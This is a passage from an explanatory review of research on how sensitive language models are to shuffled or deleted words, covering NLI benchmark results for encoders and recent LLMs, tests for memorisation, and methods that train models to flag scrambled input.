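| Shuffled single words | 82.6 | 89.1 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
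| Randomly drawn words | 71.9 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling individual words in the pretraining text lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on MNLI, and by 3.3 on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. Removing the position vectors reduced it by nearly 23 points on MNLI and left the model slightly worse than one with no pretraining. Position vectors therefore helped even a model pretrained on shuffled text.

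Either the tasks don't need word order, or the models learn what they need from the ordinary sentences in fine-tuning. When Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, they found some evidence for both. QNLI accuracy fell only slightly, and MNLI accuracy could still exceed 80%, much as in the experiments on training with scrambled pairs. Accuracy on RTE and PAWS depended more on ordinary sentences in fine-tuning.

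The shuffled model had nevertheless missed a lot of grammar. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers hid a verb and compared the probabilities each model gave to its singular and plural forms. In one set of sentences, which had at least one other noun between the subject and the verb, the ordinary model preferred the correct form 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%. Guessing would score 50%, but even the model pretrained on randomly drawn words scored 65%, so the 59% is little evidence of grammatical knowledge.

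Sinha, Jia and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. The usual tasks may be too easy, or understanding language may depend less on word order than people assume and more on world knowledge, much of which a model can infer from which words occur together. The verb test favours the first interpretation, because a model that had failed to learn basic agreement lost little accuracy on MNLI.

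### What the shuffled text still contained

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that the pretraining text still contained information about order. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and the earlier study had shuffled whole words before this step. If "typesetting" is split into "type" and "setting", the two pieces stay together and in order wherever the shuffle puts the word. The model can learn from such pieces that neighbouring positions belong together, then apply this to ordinary sentences in fine-tuning. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

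Even shuffling after the split left a trace, which Ravishankar and colleagues attribute to sentence length. Short and long sentences tend to contain different words, so the words give some information about where a sentence ends. To check this, they trained small models on randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern when they used different word frequencies for short and long sentences, but not when they used the same frequencies for every sentence.

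They also tested the full-sized models directly, by training a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence from the model's vectors for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the ordinary model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position vectors. This shows that information about position reaches the last layer. It is weaker evidence that the shuffled model knows how English sentences are ordered, because the test sentences were in normal order and the network may have just carried each word's position through.

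Harder tasks give better evidence that shuffled pretraining harms models. It lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on six tasks from outside GLUE, compared with 3.3 on GLUE without CoLA. Some of the six tasks involve working out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Without word order, a reader can't tell who explained the theory to whom. On one such dataset, WinoGrande, whose makers filtered out examples with easy cues, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model lost more than half of its lead over chance. On MNLI, it lost only about 7% of its lead over chance.

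### How much a word shuffle leaves intact

Shuffling words changes where they stand but leaves the words themselves whole. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured these effects separately. For local structure, they calculated how many pairs of neighbouring characters the altered text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. For global structure, they calculated how far the characters move, as a share of the text's length:

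IDC = (1/*k*²) × Σⱼ |new position of character *j* − old position of character *j*|

Here *k* is the number of characters. Reversing "abcd" moves the letters by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, so the score is 8/16 = 0.5, the maximum.

Turning "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" gives a displacement of 0.29 but leaves the character overlap at 0.92. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig" gives a displacement of only 0.04 but lowers the overlap to 0.32.

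Clouâtre and colleagues tested 49 such changes on GLUE. Scores correlated strongly with the overlap of neighbouring characters and only weakly with the distance moved in pretrained transformers, a transformer without pretraining, BiLSTMs and convolutional networks. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on local structure.

However, their measure of local structure mostly reflects whether the words are intact. Swapping letters ruins the words, so a bag-of-words model would fail too. The researchers tried to rule out damage to the models' vocabulary by testing networks that read single characters and by shuffling intact word pieces, but both tests still broke up the words. A need for whole words therefore explains the results at least as well as a need for the right local word order.

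### Languages other than English

The same pattern appears in many other languages. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, fine-tuned three multilingual encoders on English data and tested them on altered text in more than 120 languages. Most of these languages appear only in a task that matches sentences with their translations, and NLI covers 15. One exception was PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, where moving words lowered accuracy even if most of the local structure survived. The other was text in Chinese characters, where local changes explained less of the loss. This is probably because one character can be a whole word, such as the character for water, which can't be scrambled the way the letters of "water" can be shuffled into "rtawe".

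Russian's word endings help show who does what, but they gave two multilingual models little protection against shuffled word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, without fine-tuning, on predicting one hidden word per sentence in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. Shuffling all the words cut XLM-R's accuracy from 30.3% to 0.6% in English and from 29.3% to 1.3% in Russian. Across both models and all five languages, the relative loss was between 91% and 98%.

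Milder changes to word order did affect the languages differently. In one test, the researchers swapped words with others that depend on them grammatically, such as a verb with its subject. XLM-R's accuracy fell by 74% in English but only 50% in German.

In the table at the start of this section, the base version of XLM-R lost less than two points on STS-B after shuffling. Its predictions thus depend heavily on word order in its pretraining task and very little in STS-B after fine-tuning. But recovering one exact word is much harder than scoring similarity, and the shuffle also moves the blank. Feldman and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was avoidable.

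Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, instead trained small language models from scratch on reordered parliamentary speeches in ten European languages. They drew one new order for each sentence length and used it for every sentence of that length, so the reordering added almost no randomness to the text. The probability of drawing an order π was

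*P*(π) ∝ exp(−θ*d*)

where *d* is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore the original. At θ = 0, all orders are equally likely. A large positive θ favours the original order, and a large negative one favours its reverse.

In every language, the models were worst at predicting the next token when θ was near 0. Reversing the sentences made little difference, probably because it keeps neighbouring words together. Languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than languages with a fixed order, such as English and French. Vocabulary statistics, such as the share of the text made up of the most common words, predicted the differences between languages much better.

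Shuffling word pieces made prediction harder than shuffling whole words, especially in the Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, where words tend to have more pieces. This complicates the lesson from Ravishankar and colleagues' reply, because shuffling after words are split into pieces removes the order inside words but also destroys the words, which does more damage in Finnish than in English. Comparisons of word-order sensitivity across languages should therefore keep words whole, even though some order information then remains.

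## Do large language models still do it?

LLMs still label many scrambled pairs correctly, though probably fewer than the fine-tuned encoders of 2021 did. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of both sentences in November 2026, six LLMs kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. The earlier estimate for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which used a slightly different shuffle, was about 60%. On the harder ANLI, the LLMs kept at most 26%.

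The gap between the datasets has two obvious explanations. MNLI has been public since 2017, so LLMs may have seen its pairs during training and may recognise them even when scrambled. Alternatively, the words in an MNLI pair may be enough to predict the label, as they were for encoders. Much of the 2026 study aims to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts.

### Deleting words instead of moving them

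The study follows up two earlier ones that tested encoders mainly by deleting words. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) tagged every word in MNLI with its part of speech, then deleted one class of words at a time from both sentences in each pair. A BERT-base model trained on intact pairs scored 83.7% on intact test pairs, 74.0% without verbs and 69.8% without nouns. With only nouns and verbs left, it scored 52.9%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

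Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look. Without its nouns, one premise reads "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a". A reader can't tell what the sentences are about, but "not all" does conflict with "every single", and BERT correctly answered contradiction. It also correctly answered contradiction for "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and "The discourages to consult with any", though it may have reacted to little more than the word "discourages".

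The LLMs' poor results on shuffled ANLI continue a pattern from the 2021 study, which already suggested that ANLI is different. A RoBERTa-large trained on ANLI and three other datasets scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on ANLI's three rounds with the sentences intact. After single-word shuffling, it scored 35.5%, 33.8% and 36.0%, all close to chance.

A year later, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the deletions to eight GLUE tasks and tested whether RoBERTa might be restoring the missing words. On a paraphrase dataset, they hid the first noun of each sentence. RoBERTa predicted it correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too, so it could restore some of the text, but not much. A simpler explanation is that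 other clues remained. Among the pairs without nouns that RoBERTa labelled correctly, 76% still had a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other.

### Eight LLMs, and a correction for drift

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first reran part of this earlier work and got MNLI scores within 0.6 points of the published ones. They then tested eight LLMs with no training on the task. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. The researchers used a hosting service to run the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. The full set of tests has 19 changes to the text, including deletions, shuffles of one- to three-word pieces, and removal of the premise. The hosted models got a smaller set.

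The main measure is retention, the share of a model's lead over guessing that survives a change. We can turn it back into a score. Qwen3.8-27B labels 88.9% of intact MNLI pairs correctly and has a retention of 46% after single-word shuffling, so its score on shuffled pairs is about

33.3 + 0.46 × (88.9 − 33.3) ≈ 59%

Altering the text also makes LLMs favour a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52% on intact text, and Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96%, up from 63%. A model that nearly always gives the same answer will score close to chance, even if differences in its probabilities between pairs still help to predict the correct answer.

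To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated a *centred accuracy*. For each change to the text, they averaged the model's score for each answer over all the test pairs. They then subtracted these averages from the scores for each pair and picked the answer with the highest result. Suppose a model's average log-probabilities on shuffled pairs are −0.3 for neutral, −2.0 for entailment and −2.5 for contradiction. For one pair they are −0.5, −1.2 and −2.6, so the model answers neutral. Subtracting the averages gives −0.2, 0.8 and −0.1, so the corrected answer is entailment, the only answer that scored above its average.

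Centring raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention without nouns from 22%, based on its raw answers, to 49%. It doesn't use the gold labels, but it needs the model's scores for a whole test set, which someone asking a single question doesn't have. Centred retention therefore shows how much information about the label is left in the model's scores, and it can overstate how often the model would answer correctly.

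It also complicates the arithmetic above, which combines a raw accuracy, 88.9%, with a figure derived from centred accuracies, 46%. For Qwen3.8-27B the two kinds of accuracy are nearly equal on intact pairs, so 59% is a fair estimate. For Muse Glimmer they differ widely. Its raw accuracy on intact MNLI is only 67.2%. Without nouns it lost 25.7 centred points and kept 47% of its lead, so the full lead must have been about 25.7 / 0.53, or 48 points. That puts its centred accuracy at about 82% on intact pairs and 49% on shuffled ones.

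### The dataset matters more than the model

The table gives centred retention in percent for the six LLMs with published shuffling results. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | Single words shuffled, MNLI | ANLI | Groups of three shuffled, MNLI | ANLI | Nouns removed, MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 15 | 69 | 34 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 | 2 | 72 | 20 | 70 | 19 |
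| OLMo 3 7B | 52 | 2 | 70 | 19 | 68 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 | 18 | 50 | 32 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 26 | 64 | 44 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 | 21 | 55 | 33 | 49 | 25 |

Every model kept more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI in all three tests. With single words shuffled, the models kept an average of 45% on MNLI and 14% on ANLI. The OLMo models kept the most on shuffled MNLI but the least on shuffled ANLI, so whether they are more or less sensitive to word order than GPT-4o depends on the dataset.

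Size made no visible difference to retention, which was the same for the two OLMo models on both shuffled datasets, although the larger one was ten points more accurate on intact ANLI. Small gaps in retention on ANLI could easily be due to chance. OLMo 3 7B scored 51.4% on intact ANLI, only 18 points above guessing, so an error of 1.6 points in its shuffled score would shift its retention by about nine points.

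Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between the datasets to MNLI's shortcuts, but ANLI's premises are also much longer. The counts of deleted words in the 2021 study show that an MNLI premise has between five and six nouns on average, while a premise in ANLI's first round has between 23 and 24. A shuffled paragraph is much harder to sort out than a shuffled sentence, whatever clues the hypothesis contains.

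A shuffled ANLI passage seems to be worse than no passage. When the researchers removed the premise and left the hypothesis intact, five of the six LLMs kept more of their ANLI performance (24 to 37%) than when both texts were shuffled (2 to 26%). Qwen3.8-27B kept 15% either way. On MNLI, all six did better with the shuffled pair than with the intact hypothesis alone.

Background knowledge may help explain this. Most of ANLI's passages in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, so an LLM may know whether a readable hypothesis is true without seeing the passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. Five LLMs kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. They apparently knew the biology, since a simple classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the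 most common answer. A high score on damaged input can therefore come from knowledge of the subject, without a shortcut or memory of the test.

### Have the models memorised the test?

If memorisation explained the MNLI results, LLMs should show more signs of having seen MNLI than ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for these signs in three ways.

- They hid a word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. At first it seemed to know the items well, but it was mostly copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 29% on MNLI and 27 to 34% on the three ANLI rounds.
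- They measured how probable OLMo 3 32B found the least likely words in each item, since a model tends to find text it has seen less surprising. The first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar, probably because the model knew the Wikipedia articles.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact runs of 13 words. They found premises from 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but from only 21% of the MNLI items. Longer hypotheses, which people wrote specially for the datasets, turned up at most 4% of the time in either.

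By these measures, the models had seen more of the text in ANLI, the dataset where they handled shuffling worst. Familiar items weren't easier within a dataset either. For the four open models, the researchers compared the drop in accuracy on items whose premise they had found with the drop on the rest, across MNLI, the three ANLI rounds and five kinds of change. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

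This is decent evidence against memorisation, with some gaps. A search for exact wording misses reformatted copies of a dataset. Finding a premise in the training data also doesn't show that the model was trained on the whole pair with its gold label, and the researchers found too few hypotheses (18 of 448 on MNLI) to test whether those items held up better. Nobody outside the companies can search the hosted models' training data.

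### Pairs that the hypothesis gives away

If the shortcut explanation is right, shuffling should reduce accuracy less on pairs that a model can solve from the hypothesis alone. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used their word-count classifier, which takes only the hypothesis as input. They called the pairs it labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard".

When the words were shuffled, OLMo 3 32B lost 10.2 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, and OLMo 3 7B lost 6.7 points less. Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer also lost less on the easy pairs. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which deletes "not", "no" and "never", Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models lost more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones.

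Their other deletions suggest how much these small words matter. With only nouns and verbs left, the four open models kept 30 to 38% of their performance on MNLI. Also leaving in the adverbs raised this by 19 to 24 points, while leaving in the pronouns instead raised it by only two to four. Part-of-speech taggers usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs, which probably explains much of the difference. On ANLI, leaving in the adverbs added no more than five points.

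Hypothesis cues still can't be the whole explanation. OLMo 3 32B's centred accuracy on intact text was 93.6% on easy pairs and 87.4% on hard ones. Given its overall retention of 52%, the 10.2-point difference implies about 71% on shuffled easy pairs and 54% on shuffled hard ones, where the classifier's cues suggest the wrong label. The model may have compared the words of the two sentences, as encoders seem to do, or used cues that a simple classifier misses.

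The hosted models don't fit the prediction. None of them had a reliable advantage on easy MNLI pairs after shuffling, and when nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they can't rule out that these models memorised MNLI.

### New sentences that no model has seen

The most direct test uses new pairs that other LLMs wrote for the study, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues. Their premises come from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched and nobody reported a problem. Another 52 pairs came from sentences that Wikipedia's editors had revised, bringing the total to 368.

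A model that relies on memory should lose its advantage on both sets, since it can't have memorised either, while one that relies on MNLI's cues should do better on the first. The table shows retention in percent.

| Model | Nouns removed, MNLI-style | Cue-free | Only nouns and verbs left, MNLI-style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
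| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs when the nouns were removed. The seven tested with only nouns and verbs showed the reverse. Within the MNLI-style set, even the hosted models lost less on pairs that the classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone, so they evidently can use cues in the hypothesis.

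The agreement between the eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be, because they all labelled the same 316 pairs. If the cue-free pairs happened to depend more on their nouns, every model's results would reflect that. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so more of their content may survive when only nouns and verbs remain, which could explain part of the reversal. Another limitation is that most pairs had only one annotator.

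Cues don't explain everything here either. On the cue-free pairs without nouns, the LLMs still kept 37 to 57%, well above the 14 to 29% that the models answering directly kept on ANLI. These premises are single sentences, and the models labelled 93 to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly when they were intact, so length and difficulty probably matter as well.

The published results on the new pairs cover only deleted words, not shuffled ones. They show that LLMs can do well on damaged text they have never seen. It is reasonable to guess that the same models would keep a third to a half of their performance if the words in these pairs were shuffled, but the published results don't test this.

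### Do LLMs repair the sentence or do without?

The 2023 paper *Unnatural Error Correction* reports that GPT-4 could almost perfectly restore text with the letters scrambled inside each word. But a scrambled sentence, unlike most scrambled words, can be put back together in several sensible ways.

Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, tested separately whether models can use scrambled text and whether they can repair it. They gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 multiple-choice science questions, each with two facts that together lead to the answer. Shuffling the words of both facts hardly changed accuracy. But when asked to put shuffled facts back in order, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences.

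The larger LLaMA 2 scored 90% with the facts in normal order and 55% without them, so prior knowledge alone doesn't explain the results. Its score fell 15 points when the researchers deleted the words that the facts shared with the answer, so shuffled facts help partly because they still contain the answer's keywords. The low restoration scores are stronger evidence against perfect repair than against partial repair, because a model can work out roughly what a sentence said without reconstructing it exactly. Both models are also old now.

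More recent models have the same trouble, even when each test item has only one accepted order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Twelve LLMs restored between 12 and 31% of them when answering directly, while people restored 47 to 89%, depending on the script. The models often explained the meaning sensibly but got the order wrong. The results may differ for ordinary sentences, because a reader can recall set phrases from memory. The models did slightly worse on newly invented expressions.

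An LLM might still rebuild a scrambled sentence internally without being able to write it out. If so, its internal vectors for the scrambled sentence should become more like those for the intact one in later layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers gave two LLMs the same set of sentences and measured how closely the similarities between sentences in one model's representations matched those in the other's. The score was 0.47 when both models received intact text, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled versions. In the first layer, scrambled text matched almost as well as intact text. That gap widened through the middle of the network, while the gap between paraphrased and intact text closed.

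*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers gave LLMs a jumble of keywords followed by an ordinary question. As the models read the question, their vectors moved closer to those for the properly written text. The researchers conclude that the question helps a model infer how the keywords fit together. But both versions ended with the same question, which could explain part of the effect.

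Models can also answer from scrambled text without reconstructing it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three LLMs write out their reasoning on difficult problems, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, and made the models answer immediately from the shuffled text. On competition mathematics, OLMo 3.1 scored 77.7% with the shuffled reasoning, compared with 78.0% with the intact reasoning and 0% with none. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost no accuracy, while GPT-OSS fell from 91.3% to 62.2%. The models got their answers from the numbers in the text. Masking every digit reduced accuracy to zero, while masking the letters slightly improved it.

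On programming tasks, however, the same word shuffle cut OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.3%, because the order of the symbols in a program is part of the answer. On graduate-level science questions, shuffled reasoning kept between 42 and 71% of the benefit that intact reasoning gave over no reasoning. A version of OLMo with no instruction training tolerated shuffled mathematics just as well, so the ability seems to come from pretraining.

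For NLI, these results favour the view that LLMs answering in one word mostly work without the original word order. Partly restoring the order probably helps with short sentences. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled groups of three words instead of single words, retention on MNLI rose by 13 to 23 points, so the models use phrases that stay intact. But if a model could reliably restore the text, a shuffled ANLI passage should not be less useful to it than no passage.

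### Models that reason before answering

If a model can write before it answers, it can also try different orders, check them and then label the repaired pair. In the test with four-character expressions, step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's recovery rate from 20% to 62% and GPT-4o's from 23% to 38%, but the small Qwen-3-8B got slightly worse.

Reasoning also helps models use word order when it is intact. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested whether models follow the structure of complicated sentences or just choose what sounds plausible. On hard questions about highly complex, implausible sentences, Claude scored 15.6% when it answered directly and 60.8% when it reasoned first. So shuffling might lower a model's accuracy more when it reasons, because it makes more use of word order, or less, because it can undo some of the shuffling.

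Large language models vary in how well they handle other kinds of distorted text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways that disturbed their form. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, and some open models scored zero on certain distortions. These problems have definite answers, and the results don't show how the same models would handle a scrambled premise and hypothesis.

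Grok 4.7 is the only reasoning model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. When they deleted nouns, it retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so the usual gap between the datasets almost disappeared. They write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their table has exceptions. One is Mistral Large 3, which retained 36% and 23%, a ratio of about 1.6. It is the fairest comparison with Grok because the researchers had to score both models on raw answers.

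Grok also labelled only 400 items per task, so the margin of error on its MNLI retention alone is about 13 points, as large as Mistral's gap between the datasets. On the new pairs, Grok's retention was 50% on MNLI-style items and 42% on cue-free ones, a difference in the same direction as for all the models that answered directly.

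## Can a model be trained to notice scrambled input?

A model can be trained to notice scrambled input, at least if it is a fine-tuned encoder and the input resembles the scrambling in its training data. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa-base a fourth label, "invalid", and trained it on both altered and intact MNLI pairs. It then rejected 97.1% of altered pairs, while its accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Methods that only adjust the model's confidence did not work.

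### Better calibration doesn't help

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. RoBERTa-base was far too confident about scrambled text, so Gupta and colleagues tried three standard ways to improve calibration:

- Label smoothing trains the model towards softer targets, such as 93% for the gold label instead of 100%.
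- Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the model already labels correctly with high confidence.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's scores for the labels by a constant after training, which makes the probabilities more even.

On intact MNLI pairs, these methods reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But average agreement on the word-order changes stayed between 80% and 82%, about the same as before.

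Agreement is a poor test of temperature scaling, though, because dividing every score by the same number never changes which label scores highest. Scaling by 3.21, the constant the researchers used, makes the model less confident about intact and scrambled pairs alike. A probability of 98% becomes about 68%, and one of 95% becomes about 61%, if the other two labels share the rest equally.

### A threshold, an entropy term and a new label

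Gupta and colleagues then tested three methods meant to separate nonsense from ordinary text. The simplest rejects an input if the model's highest probability is below a threshold θ. They chose the θ that caught the most altered pairs while lowering accuracy on a held-out part of the training data by at most about three points.

The next method trains the model to be uncertain about nonsense, by adding a term to the loss:

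*L* = *L*_D − λ*H*_D′

Here *L*_D is the ordinary loss on the intact data and *H*_D′ is the entropy of the model's probabilities on the altered data. (The paper prints a plus sign, but training minimises *L*, so the sign must be negative for entropy to rise.) Probabilities of 95%, 2.5% and 2.5% have an entropy of 0.23, and three equal probabilities have 1.10. With the paper's value of λ = 0.1, moving from the first set of probabilities to the second lowers the loss by about 0.09. Agreement on altered text fell to an average of 35%, close to guessing. The model still had to choose one of the three labels, so the researchers added a threshold for rejecting inputs.

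The "invalid" label needs no new loss or threshold, because the model learns it like any other label. For this method and the entropy method, the researchers took half of the training pairs and made all nine kinds of altered text from each.

The table shows, in percent, each method's accuracy on intact pairs and the share of altered pairs it caught. The altered test pairs cover all nine transformations equally.

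| Method | MNLI, accuracy | MNLI, caught | SNLI, accuracy | SNLI, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | – | 90.9 | – |
| Threshold | 83.4 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 54.7 |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.1 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 93.5 |
| "Invalid" label | 85.4 | 97.1 | 90.9 | 98.4 |

The threshold alone does badly because RoBERTa is only slightly less confident on altered text than on intact text. A threshold also can't correct a label, so the 3.9-point drop in MNLI accuracy came entirely from correct answers that it rejected.

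The "invalid" label caused no drop in performance on SNLI but a 1.9-point drop on MNLI, although the paper's abstract describes the remedy as working "without a drop in performance". Entropy training reduced performance less on MNLI but missed almost four times as much nonsense.

### Why Omega-max stops at one third

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to give high-entropy predictions on scrambled text, using one scramble of each MNLI training pair. On MNLI, this reduced Ω-max, the share of pairs for which at least one of 100 scrambles gets the gold label, from 98.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%, as it did on SNLI and the first round of ANLI. It fell by one to three points on ANLI's other two rounds, where the model was already below chance.

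An Ω-max near one third suggests that the model now gives all scrambled text the same label. If it were guessing at random, Ω-max would be nearly 100%. Training pushes the three probabilities towards equality, but one will usually be slightly higher, say 33.4% for neutral and 33.3% for each of the others. If the model responds to all scrambled text in the same way, it predicts neutral every time, which matches the gold label for about a third of the pairs.

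This is an inference, because Sinha and colleagues don't report which labels the model gave. The score would be the same if the label varied from pair to pair but was unrelated to the gold label, as long as all 100 scrambles of a pair got the same label. However, Ω-max was between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven test sets, which fits a single label well.

The researchers say that no model came close to an Ω-max of zero, and see this as room for improvement. But a model with no information about the gold label can't score much below a third on balanced data. To reach zero, a model would have to use information about the gold label to avoid predicting it.

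### Does the training carry over to other damage?

The 97.1% result comes from a model trained and tested on the same nine transformations. To see whether models could also detect transformations they hadn't been trained on, Gupta and colleagues trained nine models with the "invalid" label, each on one transformation, and tested them on all nine. The table shows the percentage of altered inputs that four of these models caught on six of the tests.

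| Trained on | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | Replace | Repeat | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 49.5 | 81.0 | 32.9 |
| Drop | 90.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 82.9 | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Replace | 50.2 | 87.1 | 49.2 | 99.1 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| CopySort | 75.3 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

A model trained to detect shuffled text also detected sorted and reversed text almost perfectly, but it flagged only a third of the inputs with half their tokens deleted. It may have been right not to flag some of the others, since crowd workers found about 14% of such sentences comprehensible, but that explains only a small part of the misses.

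The reverse transfer worked much better. A model trained only on text with deleted tokens detected more than 90% of reordered text. One possible reason is that deletion leaves some phrases intact, so the model has to learn to flag text with only a few bad joins between words. Shuffled text has many bad joins, so a model trained on it can learn to flag only text with many.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained BERT-base to label shuffled input "invalid". Half the training examples were intact and half were shuffled, either as single words or in groups of two or three words. On MNLI, the model detected 99% of sentence pairs in which one sentence was shuffled as single words, and about 95% of those in which it was shuffled in groups of three. It wrongly labelled 1.4% of intact pairs "invalid".

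The same model also worked on ANLI, which was not in its training data. It caught between 98.7% and 100% of the pairs with single words shuffled in one sentence, and wrongly rejected no more than 1.3% of intact pairs. When the premise was shuffled in groups of three words, the model caught a larger share of the shuffled pairs on ANLI (over 99%) than on MNLI (94.5%). ANLI's premises have a median of about 54 words, compared with 16 in MNLI, so there are more places to detect the shuffle. A separate model gave similar results in Arabic.

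### Does it change how a model reads good sentences?

A model could learn to spot broken phrases and still label every intact pair by its shared words and negations. Accuracy on MNLI wouldn't reveal this, because these shortcuts work well on that dataset.

HANS is a better test because its pairs are grammatical and the overlap rules give the wrong answer on half of them. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that with the "invalid" label, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and it still got 99.6% of the entailed ones right. Ordinary BERT models in other studies scored at most about 5% on these non-entailed pairs, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise on constituent pairs, from 2.7% to 11.5%, is within the range of ordinary BERT models. On lexical overlap pairs, the model improved on the non-entailed half but got worse on the entailed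 half.

These gains may not all come from better reading. HANS sentences can sound odd, and the researchers don't explain how they scored pairs that the model called invalid. If they counted those pairs as non-entailment, the model could improve its score just by calling awkward sentences invalid.

Pham and colleagues taught RoBERTa about word order before the main task instead of adding a label. They took sentences from the task's own data, swapped two random words in each, and trained the model to tell the originals from the altered versions. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new sentences. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on the task as usual.

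The table compares RoBERTa with and without this extra step. The shuffled columns give the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct after single words were shuffled. The intact columns give ordinary accuracy, averaged over five runs for the models that had the extra step.

| Task | Shuffled, without | Shuffled, with | Intact, without | Intact, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 80.8 | 64.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
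| QNLI | 91.1 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
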